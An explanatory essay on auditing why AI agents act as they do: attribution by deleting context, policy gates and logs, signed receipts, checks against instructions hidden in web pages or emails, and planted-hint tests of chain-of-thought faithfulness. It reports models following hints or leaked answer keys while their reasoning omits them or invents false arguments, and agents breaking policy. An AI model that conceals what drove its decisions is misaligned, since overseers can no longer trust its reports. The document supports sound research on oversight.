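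To find out whether a cited document affected the answer, a tester has to delete or alter it. Deleting it may not change the answer, because the model may have learned the same information in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that ContextCite can give a supporting passage a low score for this reason. Altering the document is often more informative. Suppose a shop's agent cites a 60-day refund rule when it approves a refund for a 40-day-old order. If the shop changes "60 days" to "20 days" and the agent still approves the refund while citing the rule, the rule probably did not decide the case.

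### Passages that matter without a citation

A citation list can also leave out documents that affected the answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) aims to measure this by comparing what a model cites with what changes its output. A small model answered 7,405 questions that each require facts from more than one document. It got 53.5% right, and its citations scored 71.6% for agreement with the documents the benchmark lists as necessary. So the model often cited the right documents and still got the answer wrong.

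Neither number measures influence, because Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal tests for the full run to save computing time. Their only evidence on influence is one worked example, in which the model was asked whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited exactly the two documents it should have. After removing each of the ten retrieved documents one at a time, they labelled seven uncited documents influential and one of the two cited documents not influential. They suggest that passages about other American filmmakers may have nudged the model towards "American".

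That is possible, but the example is weak evidence for it. The influence score depends on how many words of the answer change and whether the citations change, so a "yes" reworded counts as a different answer. The scores run from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.97 across the ten documents, so even the lowest cannot have been much below 0.7. Apparently, removing almost any document led the model to rewrite nearly the whole answer. The cutoff for "influential" was normally the median score, which guarantees that about half of the documents pass. It would have helped to score a trivial change to the prompt, such as reordering the documents, for comparison.

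### An agent that is right while the wrong source waits

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers better-controlled evidence about text that should not affect an output. In its opening example, a user asks an email agent to send a contract to Alice. The prompt contains her address from a trusted directory, an outdated address from the agent's memory, and an untrusted note that names other recipients. The agent uses the right address. But if the directory lookup had failed, the agent might have sent the contract to the outdated address. The successful lookup masks that dependence, so a log of the run would show only a correct email.

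Liao and colleagues built 450 tasks like this, writing 250 themselves and adapting 200 from existing agent benchmarks. Each task has eight removable pieces of context and requires one tool call. The researchers examined the choice of tool and two of its arguments separately. This matters because an outdated address is irrelevant to whether to send an email but could be entered as the recipient. For each choice, they labelled a piece of context valid if it came from an authorised source and supported the right answer, and invalid if it came from an unauthorised source and supported a different answer.

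The paper's main experiment changes only the stated source of a sentence. A sentence such as "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items" is added to the prompt, labeled as trusted and current in one version and as untrusted and external in the other. The task, the sentence and its position stay the same. The experiment uses both sentences that contradict the right action and sentences that support it.

Across five models with public weights, switching the sentence's label between trusted and untrusted changed the action in 5.4% of cases when the sentence competed with the right action and in 1.7% when it supported that action. This difference ranged from 0.2 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on the model. When the label on a competing sentence changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of choices went from wrong to right and 1.2% went from right to wrong.

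These percentages measure how much the models respond to the label, not how much the sentence affects them. A model that obeyed every added sentence regardless of its label would score 0%. The error rates better show the sentence's effect. The models chose wrongly 6.7% of the time with no added sentence, 9.5% with a competing sentence labelled untrusted, and 12.2% with the same sentence labelled trusted. Labelling the sentence untrusted instead of trusted therefore roughly halved the increase in errors.

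The second experiment tests for masking. For each valid piece of context, Liao and colleagues compared three prompts:

- the full prompt
- a "mixed" prompt without the valid piece
- a "clean" prompt without the valid piece and without any of the invalid ones

In one task, the user authorises two bags for a flight, but an old stored preference is for four. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered two when given the full prompt. It answered four after the researchers removed the user's authorisation, and two again after they also removed the old preference. This pattern of right, wrong and right again appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 4.1%.

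Liao and colleagues caution that their rates come from a stress test, in which they deliberately filled the prompts with conflicting evidence, and do not estimate how often deployed agents go wrong. The clean prompt removes all the invalid pieces at once, so the pattern doesn't identify which of them caused the error. Some reduced prompts may no longer contain enough information to determine the answer. The source labels are only text in the prompt, and an agent might treat a real memory store or search tool differently. The researchers also used judgement in their labelling. When three outside annotators relabelled a sample, their consensus matched the researchers' labels 78.9% of the time.

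A further analysis measured the models' support for the right action under all 256 subsets of the eight pieces and calculated interaction terms like the one for the two refund documents. Combinations that included an invalid piece were more prominent than expected by chance when much of the other evidence was missing, but not when the prompt was nearly complete. A simpler score, based on how far the invalid pieces moved the model's support for the right action, predicted which actions would change somewhat better than the interaction measure did.

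For a shop reading its refund logs, the masking test is probably the most useful part. If the agent's memory holds both an outdated 90-day rule and the current 60-day one, deleting the old rule from a request the agent handled correctly will often change nothing. The shop should also remove the current rule to see what the agent uses instead.

### What removing text can get wrong

Deleting text from a prompt can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and he sometimes visits San Francisco. If a tester deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John, and the prompt now contains a false claim. Deletion also shortens the prompt and shifts the position of all the text that follows.

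A tester can delete an input or replace it, and the choice changes what the test measures. If the shop deletes the refund rule, it learns what the agent does with no rule, which may be to use a return window learned in training. If it substitutes a 30-day rule, it learns whether the agent follows the rule it is given. With a placeholder such as "[masked]", the agent can see that something is missing, and a cautious agent might refuse for that reason alone. None of these is the correct baseline in general, so an influence score means little unless the report also states how the input was changed.

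Scores can also miss influence that passes through earlier parts of the answer. Suppose a document gives a man's year of birth and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite holds the preceding text fixed when it scores a statement, so it may find no source for the man's age, which the model can work out from the previous sentence. In the terms used earlier for the customer's tier, ContextCite measures the document's direct effect on the second sentence and misses most of the total effect.

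A more basic difficulty is that a context with half its sentences missing is unlike anything the model normally receives, so the model may not behave as it does on ordinary prompts. Researchers encountered this problem years before applying these methods to language models.

### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

Input attribution became popular with image classifiers. In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed how sensitive a classifier's output was to a tiny change in each pixel and displayed the result as a heat map called a saliency map. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It switches features of an input on and off at random and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. A year later Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, showing that one choice of those weights yields Shapley values. ContextCite is essentially LIME applied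 to generated text, with every subset of the context weighted equally. In comparisons by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, equal weighting worked better than SHAP's weighting.

Three negative results damaged confidence in these methods:

- Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely. Plain gradient maps did change, but some popular methods, including one called guided backpropagation, went on producing much the same picture. They were mostly tracing edges in the image.
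- Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the unnatural inputs. They built a classifier that predicted reoffending from a defendant's race on real records but switched to a harmless feature whenever an input looked artificial. LIME and SHAP mostly saw the artificial inputs, so their explanations often put the harmless feature first.
- Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods whose scores add up to the total change in the output and combine linearly across models, as SHAP's do. They proved that for reasonably flexible models such scores can be no better than random guessing at answering simple questions, such as whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

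The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't show that SHAP usually does this badly. Slack and colleagues' classifier was also deliberately built to deceive. But a language model could produce the same problem by accident if it handles prompts with gaps differently from complete ones.

Researchers have partly answered these criticisms by testing the scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether their scores predicted the effect of new deletions and whether they could be used to find an instruction planted in the context. A meaningless heat map could not do either reliably. However, a model's response to deletions may not be a good guide to its normal behaviour, and predicting the effect of more deletions doesn't settle that question. The matched labels in Liao and colleagues' experiment avoid most of this problem because both versions of the prompt are complete.

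Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether the 60-day window matters, the shop can rerun the model with a 70-day-old order, without needing a score for every sentence in the prompt.

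## When a logged policy check is a cause

A policy check is any rule or classifier that inspects an input, a draft or a proposed action and can allow, block or alter it. The refund record from the opening example lists one policy check, the refund limit, as "passed". The agent would have issued the same refund without this check, so the check was not one of the reasons for the refund.

Other checks do change outputs. What would have happened without a check depends mostly on where it comes in the process and what it did in that case.

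| Where the policy acts | What the log usually holds | What would have differed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | the wording or its version | anything from nothing to the whole output; only a test can tell |
| Filter on the input | "clean", or a list of removals | nothing if it removed nothing; otherwise the model would have read different text |
| Gate on a draft or tool call | "passed" or "blocked" | nothing if it passed; otherwise the blocked draft would have gone out |
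| Check that sends a draft back for rewriting | the final verdict, sometimes the number of attempts | nothing if the first draft passed; otherwise that draft would have gone out |
| Check after release | "passed" or "flagged" | nothing in this output, though perhaps something in later ones |

Input filters can matter more than the later checks. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a design for assistants that watch a shared screen, with separate checks on what the assistant sees, stores and says. If the screen shows a support ticket and a secret access key, the input filter replaces the key before the model reads anything, so the model responds to an altered screen. In one test, the full set of checks left exactly as much sensitive text recoverable as the input filter did alone, though a log would still list the later checks as having run.

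A filter can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the secret. When Negi and Beshane tested their filter on types of screen they had held back for testing, it kept only about 76% of the text the assistant needed for its task.

### Permitting an output and shaping it

When a policy check passes a draft, it allows the draft's release but doesn't change the content, which the model has already written. The check does affect what happens next if it blocks the draft or sends it back.

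By the but-for test, the pass was a cause of the refund only in comparison with a "blocked" verdict, which would have stopped the refund. Compared with having no gate, the pass made no difference. And since every output the system releases needs a pass, the pass can't explain why the agent approved this refund instead of refusing it.

Suppose that 10% of an agent's drafts violate the policy. The gate catches 90% of those and never blocks a good draft, and the agent starts afresh after each block until a draft passes. For 1,000 requests:

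1. The agent writes 100 first drafts that violate the policy. The gate blocks 90 of them and misses 10.
2. The other 910 first drafts go out. These are 91% of all releases, and they are exactly what would have gone out without the gate.
3. The agent redrafts the 90 blocked requests until each one passes.
4. Among drafts that pass, whether first or later ones, 10 in every 910 violate the policy. So about 1.1% of releases still violate it.

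The gate reduced violations from 100 to about 11, a large effect for the shop, but it made no difference to 91% of the individual outputs. If the log stores only the final verdict, all 1,000 records read "passed", and nobody can tell which 90 the gate changed. Logging the number of attempts would identify those 90.

Agents rarely start afresh after a block. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a second language model to check tool calls, and when it blocks one, it returns a message naming the missing step or the next question to ask. *PolicyGuide* (2026) extends such guidance from single actions to the whole workflow. This guidance becomes part of the agent's context, so it can influence later actions that pass at the first attempt. The 91% figure therefore applies only to runs without an earlier block. An agent's instructions may also tell it about the gate and so lead it to avoid proposing actions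 the gate would reject.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured what gates do in a simulated airline whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. They put four gates in front of the tools. Calls that passed ran unchanged, while the agent received a reason for each rejection and could try something else. With a small model, GPT-4o-mini, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% of runs, but the increase was uneven:

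- On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked at least one call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.
- On the 24 tasks where no gate blocked anything, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference whose confidence interval includes zero.

A gate doesn't change the calls it passes, so the 5-point rise in the second group is probably variation between runs. An organisation that adds a gate and sees a similar rise could easily attribute it to the gate, even if the gate never blocked a call.

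Blocking a call also doesn't guarantee a good result. About two-thirds of runs on the first group of tasks still failed with the gates on. When Reddy and colleagues audited the gates, all 161 of one gate's blocks were correct, but only 5% of another's were. A "blocked" entry is good evidence that a check changed the run, but much weaker evidence that the call broke the policy.

"Passed" can also mean that the check didn't examine the action properly. If one of Reddy and colleagues' gates crashes, the system records the error and lets the call through. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a similar gap in software that authorises coding agents' actions. A call that matches no rule can be allowed by default, so a rule about file paths may have no effect if the path isn't in the field the rule checks. Recording which rule matched, and on what values, avoids this confusion.

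### Policy in the prompt and policy in code

Policy text in a prompt may or may not affect the model's output, so testing its influence means removing or changing it, as with a retrieved document. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that agents violated the rules in 286 of 300 risky runs without the policy text and in 122 of 300 with it, even though the prompt left out some facts the agents needed to apply the rules.

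With the policy text in the prompt, 178 of 300 runs complied, compared with 14 without it. The text therefore probably made the difference in most of the compliant runs, unlike a gate that passes most drafts unchanged. But all 300 logs would show the same policy, including the logs of the 122 runs that violated it.

The failure rate can be high even when the agent has the full policy. On the same airline benchmark, *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that 66.3% of the calls that changed a booking or other record violated the policy when it was only in the prompt. That figure depends on a strict reading of the rule about customer confirmation, and a looser reading gives 36.8%. With a different model, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found wrongful actions in 54 of 100 runs. Neither result measures how much the policy text influenced the agent, because neither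 has a comparison run without the policy. They show only that the policy's presence in the log is poor evidence of compliance.

Yu and colleagues then translated the policy into code that checks each tool call. Violations fell to 2.6% of record-changing calls in the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a simulated shop. The counts behind those percentages suggest that the gates worked differently in the two settings:

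| Record-changing calls | Policy only in the prompt | With gates in code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: violating | 234 | 3 |
| Airline: compliant | 119 | 113 |
| Shop: violating | 188 | 40 |
| Shop: compliant | 423 | 542 |

In the airline, the forbidden calls mostly disappeared and the number of compliant calls barely changed. In the shop, compliant calls rose by 119, so the agent seems to have often revised calls the gate had blocked to make them acceptable.

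People can also read the influence of a rule in code directly. If a line of code blocks any refund above $200, they can tell whether it would block a refund of $80, $199 or $201 without running the model. They can see that the line doesn't use the customer's tier, so the tier could have affected the check's result only by changing the amount.

This works only if the model doesn't supply the facts that the code checks. Yu and colleagues let their gates use tool results and the customer's own messages, but never the model's claims. If the agent fills in a field called "customer confirmed" and the code checks only that field, the rule is perfectly predictable, but the verdict still depends on the model's claim. A check that is itself a language model, such as PolicyGuard, has no rule written in code to inspect, so its influence needs testing like any other model's.

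Readable code can also run exactly as written and still apply the wrong rule. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication. For the airline, automatic checks and a vote over repeated translations cut 79 candidate rules to 10. Some errors appear only when the rules are applied. During development, the researchers replayed the rules over old transcripts and found one that looked sound but would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs that had completed the task correctly.

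### When recorded code makes the choice

When code makes a decision, a record is guaranteed to show what caused it, as long as the record contains the exact code that ran and everything the code read. For example, the age system described earlier approves any order under 30 days old. If its code reads only the order's age, a record of that age and the code shows what caused the decision, and anyone can use it to compute what would have happened if the order had been 45 days old.

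*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) applies this idea to choices among several options. The software lists ways to fulfil a request, removes those the policy forbids, ranks the rest and takes the top one. It then stores a "decision artifact" with the candidates, the reason for each rejection and the final choice. Chernov tested a prototype on rules and sample cases from a public library for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. He could re-derive all 10 selections from the record alone. He could also use the record to answer all six of his audit questions, such as what else the system had considered, but could answer only two from an ordinary log of approvals and rejections.

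Ten decisions, each between two candidates, are a very small test, as Chernov acknowledges. The re-derivation is also narrow, because it only picks the highest-ranked candidate that the record marks as having passed, without needing the policies or the original inputs. If the software had logged a wrong policy result and acted on it, the re-derivation would still match. The 10 out of 10 result therefore confirms that the choices followed from the recorded verdicts and ranking, but not that those were right.

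The record may also leave out whether the policy changed the choice. In Chernov's design, the software scores only the candidates that pass the policy filter. If the filter removes option A and the software picks option B, nobody can tell from the scores whether A would otherwise have won. Logging scores for the rejected options too, without using them in the choice, would make it possible to tell.

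Chernov treats language models and planners as separate components that an organisation can plug in, and his tests don't measure how the system generates or ranks candidates before the code chooses one. Suppose a model proposes a refund with a score of 0.8 and store credit with a score of 0.6, and both pass the policy. The record can correctly show that the code chose the refund because it scored higher, but it can't show why the model gave the refund 0.8 or why the model never proposed a replacement item. Finding that out would require experiments on the model's inputs.

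### What a signed receipt proves

Several projects now issue receipts for policy decisions, small signed records that outsiders can verify later. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents one such system, RuntimeGuard-AI V2. Its receipt includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact policy source, so an operator can't attach a newer policy to an old decision unnoticed. The receipt also records whether the decision record was written to durable storage before the system replied. In tests that used a single text-matching rule, waiting for that write raised the median time per decision from about 0.14 milliseconds to 16.

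Beshane acknowledges that the signature shows that the holder of a key signed a statement, but does not prove that the policy code or the model ran. The system also accepts the model name the caller gives without checking it. Unless an outsider keeps copies, an operator could omit records or show different histories to different people. *Notarized Agents* (2026) notes that in several such schemes the operator's side holds the signing key, so the operator is in effect vouching for itself.

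A valid signature can even cover a record that contradicts itself. Zhou created properly signed receipts in which a field, such as the decision, disagreed with the log entry the receipt referred to. His verification software accepted these receipts because it lacked five comparisons, and rejected them once he added those comparisons. He also found that one component joined the parts of a command with spaces before recording it. Two different commands could therefore produce the same record, and no later check could fix this.

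Some designs check more than the signature. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the verifier rerun the recorded action against the recorded policy to see whether it gets the same verdict. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use a protected area of the server's hardware to certify that a named safety filter ran. They warn against treating this as proof of safety. The content filter they tested caught only 54% of unsafe material. At that catch rate, about 4.9% of releases in the earlier calculation would still violate the policy, instead of 1.1%.

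These proofs all concern the check, so if the verdict was "passed", even a perfect receipt doesn't show why the model produced the output. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) suggests a field that records whether a safety intervention affected the result, which would be more useful for finding the cause.

### Checks that run a counterfactual

A few recent checks defend agents against instructions hidden in web pages, emails or other outside content by testing what caused a proposed action before allowing it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent with the influence of outside content weakened and checks whether it still proposes the same tool call. This roughly doubles the amount of text the models process. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out ablation to compare the influence of the user's request with that of each piece of outside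 content, and intervenes when outside content dominates.

Logs from such checks contain the results of interventions, so they are better causal evidence than an ordinary "passed" entry. But a reader needs to know which model the check ran on. Kim and colleagues save time by measuring influence on a smaller stand-in model, so the logged scores describe the agent only to the extent that the two models respond alike.

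Even an accurate influence score doesn't show whether the user authorised the action. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without supplying her account number. The agent looks it up with a banking tool, and the result has to influence the payment. They built 24 cases in which they moved one necessary value from the user's message to a legitimate tool's result, without changing the action or the user's permission. In their reconstruction of CausalArmor's score, this harmless change made all 24 cases look more like attacks. On average, it moved the score further than switching to an action the user had not authorised. A log entry that reads "blocked: outside content drove this action" could therefore identify the cause correctly even when the action should have been allowed.

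## Whether stated reasoning mentions what influenced the answer

A limit written in code shows exactly what the check compared, but the refund agent's stated reasoning may leave out factors that affected its decision, because the model wrote it and nothing in the software makes the model list them all. To measure how often stated reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, leaves out something important, researchers plant an influence in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

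### The planted-hint test

The test uses multiple-choice questions and has five steps:

1. Ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Estimate how many of those moves would have happened by chance.
5. Count how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

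The result is a rate:

- Mention rate = moves to the hinted option in which the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ (all moves to the hinted option − moves expected by chance)

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions with four options each (the numbers are invented). When a hint is added, 240 answers change to the hinted option and 40 change to one of the other two options, which nothing in the prompt favours. If random changes are equally likely to land on any option, about 20 of the 240 changes were also random, which leaves 220 attributable to the hint. The reasoning mentions the hint in 66 cases, so the mention rate is 66/220, or 30%, compared with 66/240, or 27.5%, without the correction.

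The correction is small here because the hint is strong. If only 60 answers had changed to the hinted option, a third of those changes would have been random, and there would have been no influence from the hint to mention in those 20 cases.

### From shoppers to reasoning models

Psychologists have run a version of this test on people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory of why someone would choose that way. Such an explanation is correct only when the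 plausible cause happens to be the real one.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues applied the idea to language models by reordering the options in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and often gave detailed arguments for the wrong option.

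In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 39% of the time. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models in training for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time, and they often made up false arguments for their answers.

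### Results from 2026

The rates in newer tests are generally higher. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 questions, using six types of hint. The answer moved to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size barely predicted the rate.

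These rates depend heavily on the counting method. Young's main method used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method accepted any matching phrase, such as one about what the professor believes, and passed the remaining cases to three other judge models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
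|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row suggests that models nearly always mention the professor, but in almost half of the cases don't present the opinion as the reason for their answer. An auditor who reads "The professor says C, but let me work it out" wouldn't learn that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

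Estimates of how often DeepSeek-R1 mentions the hints that influenced its answers vary with the study's design. Chen and colleagues put the rate at 39%, Chua and Evans (2025) at 59%, and Young at 74.8%. Young suggests that his rate is higher because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous, and the company serving the model may have updated it. His formula also doesn't correct for chance. A mention rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, so a shop can't look up a single figure for the model it uses.

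Whether a model mentions an influence also depends on the type of influence. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most of what a business gives its agent is meant to be helpful, so if this pattern holds more widely, ordinary records would often omit what influenced the output.

Young also ran a keyword search for references to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers that users see. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though the final answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to mention much. Either way, a log that keeps only the agent's reply to the customer would lose most of these acknowledgements.

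Less is public about the most capable commercial models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, which is different from how often the reasoning mentions what influenced an answer. OpenAI also reports that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and in those cases there is no text to check for influences on the answer. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five indicators, including scores on a range of faithfulness tests, and found that none of the three leading developers publishes all five.

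### Influences that arrive through a tool

Hint tests usually put the hint in the user's message, but the refund agent gets its rules and customer data from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two routes on 15 models with public weights. In one scenario, a user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also sees evidence of the user's politics, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which it has to infer the user's views. The same text appears in either the user's message or a tool result.

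Gema and colleagues looked for reasoning in which the model states that it is tailoring the answer to the user's preference, which is a stricter test than looking for a mention. Among answers that matched the preference, all 15 models stated this less often when the evidence came from a tool, with gaps from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference.

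Some of this gap could be due to chance. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model took a side with the evidence present and had not committed to one without it. This makes it likely that the evidence influenced the model, but doesn't establish it in each case. Each scenario appeared with evidence for both sides, so a model that took sides without regard to the user's views could match them up to half of the time. The actual rate was between 43% and 58%. If tool results influenced models less often than messages did, more of the matches in tool-result cases would be coincidences, and the models would have no tailoring to report.

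Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap between the two routes for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less likely to disclose the influence of evidence in the user's message. Adding "cite everything that influenced you" to an agent's instructions therefore may not make its records more complete.

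Even a careful reader may learn little from the reasoning. Gema and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 with the reasoning, and at most 0.02 lower without it. For evidence from tools, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

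Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have read too much into these omissions. A model's computation is spread over many components working in parallel, so a few paragraphs of text can only summarise it, and an accurate summary can still leave things out. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from unfaithfulness, where the text doesn't match how the model reached its answer.

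Researchers gave hints to three small models and found that the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer. They then tested whether the answer still depended on this reasoning by replacing the text with three dots or training the model to forget single steps. For some models, the answer changed often enough that more than half of the reasoning texts judged unfaithful for omitting the hint counted as faithful by these tests.

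Their most interesting evidence splits the hint's effect in two, much as holding the refund rule in place split the effect of the customer's tier. They had the model write reasoning once without the hint and once with it, then mixed the pieces:

- Direct effect: add the hint to the question but keep the reasoning written without it.
- Indirect effect: leave the hint out but insert the reasoning written under its influence.

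Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.2 with neither the hint nor the hinted reasoning, 0.45 with only the hint, and 0.5 with only the hinted reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect 0.3. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The inserted reasoning never named the professor, but the hint had changed its argument, and the changed argument made the hinted answer more likely. Results for two larger models were mostly similar, but when hints were hidden in metadata, reasoning from one of them, Qwen-3-32B, made the hinted answer less likely.

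This shows that the text can carry a hint's influence. It doesn't rule out rationalisation, because a model that settled on C from the start and then wrote a one-sided case for it would produce the same result. Inserting that case into a fresh prompt would probably make C more likely.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many answers to the same question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* samples mentions the hint. If *n* samples follow the hint and *c* of those mention it, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor hint and 16 samples, the estimate was close to 0.9 for one model but below 0.5 for the other two small models. Extra samples made little difference with the less conspicuous hints. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness.

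A model can score about 0.9 even if it mentions the hint in few of its runs. If it did so in a random 13% of them, the chance of at least one mention in 16 runs would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava respond to the concern that they are picking out favourable runs by arguing that random mentions would make the curves rise for every type of hint. But a curve would also stay flat if the model almost never mentioned that type. A record also holds only one run, so its reader can't see what the other 15 might have contained.

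Their judge was also poor. Only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated two of their tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and got the same results.

The objection does show that a reader can't conclude from an omitted hint that the written steps had no effect on the answer, though this inference is common. Barez and colleagues accept that incomplete reasoning can still be informative, but maintain that nobody should rely on it as an explanation without further checks.

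The objection doesn't help someone who reads a record to find out what caused a decision. Suppose a customer threatens to post a bad review, and the threat leads the agent to write three sentences about a dented box and then approve the refund. The sentences may have produced the approval, as Zaman and Srivastava would expect. But the agent would have refused without the threat, and a manager who reads the record would think the dented box was the reason for the refund. The record is not causally faithful, because it omits a factor that the approval depended on.

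### Changing a factor that the reasoning calls decisive

The hint test checks for influences that the reasoning leaves out. A tester can also change a factor that the reasoning presents as decisive and see whether the answer changes. The refund agent wrote that it was approving the refund because the order was inside the 60-day window. If the agent still approves when the shop changes only the order's age, to 70 days, the stated reason was probably not needed for the approval.

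The two tests cover different kinds of error:

| | Factor made a difference | Factor made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning credits the factor | accurate | false claim |
| Reasoning doesn't credit it | omission | accurate |

The hint test checks only whether the reasoning mentions a factor that influenced the answer (the left-hand column), so a model could score 100% by crediting everything in its prompt. Changing the factors that the reasoning credits checks whether they influenced the answer (the top row), but a model could do well there by naming one obvious influence and leaving out five others.

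A failed test is inconclusive if another factor, such as gold membership, was also enough by itself for approval. The claim also has to be specific enough to test. "The amount is small" can't be tested on a $120 refund until someone decides what "small" means. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat any description a model gives of its behaviour as faithful to the extent that it matches what the model does on related inputs. On this view, a useful explanation lets a reader predict other decisions.

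### Training models to report their influences

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses this kind of prediction as a training target. The method pairs two versions of a question, one with a cue, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and one without.

1. The model answers both versions.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question along with the first model's reasoning and answer. It predicts what the first model answered without the cue.
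3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence plainly, with up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction from the simulator.
5. Training makes the faithful texts more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The process then repeats for up to six rounds.

The score penalises both omissions and false claims. It is √(recall × specificity), where recall is the share of real influences that the simulator identifies, and specificity is the share of cues that had no influence that it correctly rules out. If a model named every cue as an influence, recall would be 1 and specificity 0, so the score would be 0.

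Training raised this score by about 35 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. Describing the test to the model in its prompt or telling it to reason for longer helped less. Larger models were no more faithful before training, though they gained more from it. The training allows models to follow cues as much as before, such as by deferring to the professor, provided that their reasoning makes this clear.

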